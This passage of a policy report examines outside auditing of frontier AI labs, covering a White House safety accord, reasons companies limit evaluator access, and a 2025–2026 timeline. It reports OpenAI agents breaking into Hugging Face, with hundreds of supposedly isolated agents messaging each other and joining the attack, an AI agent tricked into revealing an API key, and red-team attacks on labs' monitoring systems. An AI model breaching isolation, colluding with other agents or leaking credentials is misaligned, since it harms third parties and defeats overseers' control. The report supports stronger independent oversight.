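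The paper also proposes ways to reduce a company's influence over its auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. The paper also calls for work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

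Employees of METR and Apollo Research are among the co-authors, so some of the people recommending more audits would probably carry them out. But several of the proposed rules would make that work harder to get and keep, so their self-interest is less of a concern. A bigger problem is that the plan depends on companies adopting it voluntarily or a law requiring them to.

### The White House accord

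On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. It is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls" and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they worked. A committee of the company's board would then consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signers said it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

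The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with a government task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire its external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported these deadlines on December 6. The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

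Oddly, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards they will be audited against. A good auditor could use that month to push for stricter standards. But each company sets its own, and an auditor can find a company fully compliant with standards that require very little.

The published deadlines also don't specify who counts as independent. The word "hire" suggests that each company will pick and pay its own auditor, as HireVue and pymetrics did. The deadlines come with no minimum level of access, no limit on redactions and no duty to publish, so a company could show the report only to its board and still do what it promised.

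An auditor would report a serious fault to a committee of the company's directors. The committee could order a delay or a repair, and its members have some reason to take a written warning seriously because they might later face shareholders or a court. But the accord gives the auditor no power to require either step, and a company that missed a deadline would break only a voluntary promise. None of the five deadlines concerns people who test a model uninvited, so the housing researcher would still have the same ordinary account at the start of 2027.

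## Why companies kept outside access narrow

People who study the problem offer five explanations for why outsiders still have so little access: researchers fear lawsuits, companies fear what testers will find, deep access endangers security, no law required companies to open up, and too few people can do the work. All five are partly true, so examples of each do little to show which is the main cause. A better test is to work out what would have happened if a given explanation were the main cause, then check whether it did.

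None of the five explanations passes every test. The lack of a legal duty explains the most, because it left each company free to decide how much the other four mattered. But it doesn't show which of those four mattered most to the companies, and there is much less evidence about their motives than about what they did.

### The industry's stated case

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, wrote in *Third-Party Assessments* that its members see outside assessment as a complement to their own testing, useful "where appropriate". Outsiders can check a company's work, try different methods, or supply knowledge it lacks, for instance about pathogens. Under the members' approach, they should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and only after showing that they can protect it.

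The Forum gave several reasons for caution. Few organizations could do this work rigorously and securely. No technical standards existed, so two assessors' results might not be comparable. Repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and repeating them exactly might expose trade secrets. Nobody had found a lasting way to pay for assessments either.

The Forum's members didn't mention lawsuits or bad publicity, but a company that worried about them would be unlikely to say so. The members were also discussing only assessors whom developers engage, so their reasons don't explain why a company would refuse to protect someone with an ordinary account, who sees no secrets and takes up little staff time. The Forum even acknowledged that the most dangerous attacks might come to light only after release, when many different people probe a system, which is a good argument for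 tolerating uninvited testers.

### Theft and misuse

People who put security first argue that nobody can undo a leak of a frontier model, so each additional person with deep access adds a risk that may outweigh what the public learns. If security were the main reason for narrow access, companies would closely guard weights and models without safeguards but be generous with everything else, such as testing time and explanations for bans.

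AI companies have certainly guarded their models' weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) covers a technical report by thirty researchers, led by Andrew Trask of the privacy technology group OpenMined. The researchers knew of no case in which a developer had given an outside evaluator readable frontier weights so that the evaluator could keep its test questions secret. Evaluators normally send their questions through the company's API, where the company can read them. The team tried a "double-blind" test, meant to protect both sides' secrets, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, so the method may not yet suit the largest ones.

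Evaluators have also had security failures. In 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, a flaw in an app written largely by AI had silently disabled the app's login check. The attackers got an AI agent to reveal the key and used it for three weeks. METR didn't notice, because its experiments normally use so much AI. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards could have done far more harm.

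Security is a weaker explanation for the limits on testing time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had already accepted most of the security risk by letting the evaluators in, although a longer test does give a thief more opportunities. The release schedule is a more likely reason for the short tests, since a month of outside testing can delay a launch.

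Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information" and some could help malicious actors.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but a rival can also use it to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. Because distillation requires only prompts and answers, companies have a reason to police ordinary accounts as well as deep access.

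In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. The agencies said in a joint advisory that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They said the companies used resellers that hid where requests came from, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and got models to write out their reasoning. The agencies also said the Chinese government was "likely" aware. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they presented this as an inference, without direct evidence.

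An audit can look like distillation. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. The hypothetical housing researcher sent 10,000 prompts, most of them about renting, and opened a second account after a ban. By volume alone, she would look more suspicious than the average account in that campaign. Google described one attack on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, only ten times as many as she sent.

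The agencies' advice could also spoil an audit without the auditor knowing. The agencies told companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. SecureWorld reports that the altered answers might contain shallower reasoning, and that companies should not tell the suspects about the changes. The agencies want companies to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators, but a company can inform only the researchers it knows about. If a company mistook an uninvited auditor for a distiller, the auditor could publish measurements of a degraded model that ordinary customers never use.

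Distillation is a serious reason to monitor accounts, but the evidence of it came too late to explain why companies first restricted access. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. Bucknall and Trager had already described academics' shallow access in 2023, and Longpre and colleagues found in early 2024 that most protections for researchers were missing. Companies may have feared copying before they caught anyone, but that is a guess. Distillation also can't justify withholding a promise not to sue researchers, because the promise can exclude copying, as the 2024 safe harbor proposal did.

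### Researchers' fear of the law

Lawyers who advise auditors would start with the chilling effect, in which fear of legal action deters researchers from attempting studies, so companies never have to refuse them. If this were the main reason access stayed narrow, researchers would prefer models they can run without an account, and a company that promised not to sue would attract more outside testing than its rivals.

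Researchers clustered on models with downloadable weights. These models stay the same during a study, and researchers can inspect their internals. The academics whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed also often chose projects according to the access they had. The clustering would probably have happened even if nobody had feared a lawsuit, so it doesn't show whether legal fear or shallow access drove researchers' choice of models.

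OpenAI's decision to extend its safe harbor in January 2024 could provide a better test. Researchers could compare the number of studies of OpenAI's models before and after that date with the same counts for a developer that made no new promise, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The results would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI ran the most popular chatbot and kept releasing new models. Few other companies have made comparable promises, so there are few other cases to study.

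Legal fear also can't explain why invited evaluators got narrow access. Evaluators with a signed contract have little reason to fear a hacking claim over tests the contract permits, yet some got only a week of access. The law may explain why many independent audits never happened, but the companies could have removed much of the fear themselves with a clear written promise not to sue.

### Bad publicity and evidence for lawsuits

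Critics think the companies saw no advantage in widening access. An outside auditor's report can embarrass a company or give plaintiffs material for a lawsuit, and a company that never learns of a fault can't be accused of knowing about it and doing nothing. If companies were mainly trying to avoid embarrassment and liability, they would keep control of publication and steer outsiders toward subjects unlikely to lead to lawsuits.

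Some of what AI companies did is consistent with a concern about lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI's bounties reward people who find ways to hijack an agent or misuse biology, but probably not people who find biased housing advice. Charnock and colleagues write that one risk of granting deeper access is reputational damage to the company if worrying behavior becomes public. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that when Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered in September 2026 to embed evaluators, he reserved the right to redact security-sensitive, proprietary and "legally privileged" information. Legal privilege matters mostly in lawsuits and investigations, which Anthropic's lawyers evidently had in mind.

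Amodei also said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, was unconvinced and told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Companies have let outsiders publish some very unflattering findings, which counts against this explanation. Anthropic allowed METR to say that the company's evidence was inadequate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR, which spent six days on site without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR then reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

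OpenAI may have given up less through that openness than it seems. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. OpenAI therefore could not have kept the incident quiet, and a credible investigator may have served it better than silence.

Frontier developers have an obvious incentive to refuse outside access, since it could lead to bad press or a lawsuit. But no public document appears to show a developer refusing for that reason, so the motive remains an inference.

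### Too few evaluators

Companies and evaluators agree that qualified people are scarce. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says that "the AI universe is a very small one". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team.

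Many engagements have been very small. According to METR's published updates, one employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and later two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI. METR seems to be shorter of staff than of money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Other evaluators may have less funding, and the Frontier Model Forum listed funding as an unsolved problem for the whole field.

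Evaluators were available for the short tests of the Claude models, but the company's timetable limited them. This suggests that a shortage of evaluators was not the main reason outside access stayed narrow. If it had been, companies would have had standing offers of access that nobody could take up.

The shortage also seems manageable, based on a rough calculation. METR's study of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of work for one person. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. If five developers each needed three studies of METR's size a year, about eight people could do them all. Thorough evaluations would need several times as many people, because METR examined only one question and relied heavily on Anthropic's figures. The total would still be only dozens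 of specialists, though they would be hard to find.

Requiring real independence makes the search harder. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and organization leaders, says developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Personal ties are harder to rule out. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

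The shortage may partly result from narrow access. People learn to audit frontier models by auditing them, and until recently very few got the chance.

Companies also lack staff to set up outside access, supervise it and answer questions. Some access is probably narrow because of neglect. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists obstacles that can arise without any intent to restrict access, such as very low request limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and overloaded services that switch to a weaker model without notice.

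None of this applies to auditors the company hasn't invited. They supply their own staff and mostly need the company not to interfere with their work.

### What happened when the pressure rose

Supporters of regulation argue that companies will offer too little outside testing until they are required to offer more, because it takes up the company's time and exposes its secrets while most of the benefit goes to the public. If this argument is right, access should widen when a law takes effect or seems likely to.

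| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Outside evaluators get about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests |
| September 2025 | Outside evaluators get about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| March 2026 | METR publishes the results of its three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
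| August 2026 | The European Commission gains the power to fine AI developers; METR starts work inside Anthropic and publishes its investigation of OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise evaluators employee-like access; six companies sign the White House accord |
| October 2026 | Anthropic announces that six METR employees are working in its offices |
| November 2026 | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors |

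The Code by itself made no visible difference to testing time, since evaluators got about a week both before and after it. The Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year. Access was growing by March 2026, before the break-in and the fines, but it grew much faster from August. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported only one staff interview in all the outside assessments its co-authors knew of. By the end of October, METR had held about 15 at Anthropic alone.

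The break-in, the new European powers and the accord all came within about three months, so the dates can't show which mattered most. The break-in may also have persuaded companies by exposing a gap in their testing. Apollo Research explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, and that such tests could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in making this point because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the point is sound.

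No American law required any of this. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before the governor signed it, and the rules Illinois passed in July 2026 measure companies only against their own promises, as Irwin reports. But an audit law was becoming more likely. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A company that expects such a law has good reason to set up an arrangement it likes before the law passes.

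When access is voluntary, a company can also sign agreements that grant less than it promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of four evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing the company to do anything, but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

All these gains went to evaluators the companies had invited. Pressure seems to work, but it has pushed companies toward access they can control.

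### Governments and academics

Companies gave government testers, who are used to handling secrets, more access than academics in some respects, as they might if security were their main concern. Government testers examined several versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety filters, while academics in OpenAI's researcher program get only credits for its public models.

But Britain's AI Security Institute got no more time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Apollo did, and the evaluators with desks at Anthropic come from METR, a private non-profit. Being invited by the company seems to matter more than being a government body. The difference between governments and academics also fits the publicity explanation, because a government can keep its findings private. This comparison rests on a few cases that companies or testers chose to describe, and governments may have undisclosed access.

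### How far the comparison with social media goes

The Cambridge Analytica scandal also gave Facebook good reason to be careful with academics, but the company then cited privacy to shut out New York University researchers whose browser extension didn't collect personal posts. AI companies could similarly cite the real danger of distillation to justify rules so broad that they also restrict people who pose no danger.

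The privacy argument applies only partly to audits of frontier models. Platform auditors often want data about people who haven't agreed to take part. The housing researcher's prompts describe tenants she made up, so her study exposes nobody, but she would face the same objection if she asked for real users' conversations.

AI developers have stronger commercial and security reasons to restrict outside access than platforms did. A competitor can reproduce some of a model's abilities from its answers, but could not have rebuilt Facebook from scraped posts. A stolen model might also help someone make a pathogen, a risk that a stolen copy of Facebook's code would not pose.

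Platforms and AI developers also differ in how access has changed. X and Meta took away tools that researchers already had, whereas AI developers let invited evaluators see much more in 2026 than in 2025. There is also stronger evidence that platforms punish criticism than that AI developers do. The timing of Facebook's ban on the New York University team was suspicious. In the nearest known AI case, Midjourney suspended Reid Southen without explanation.
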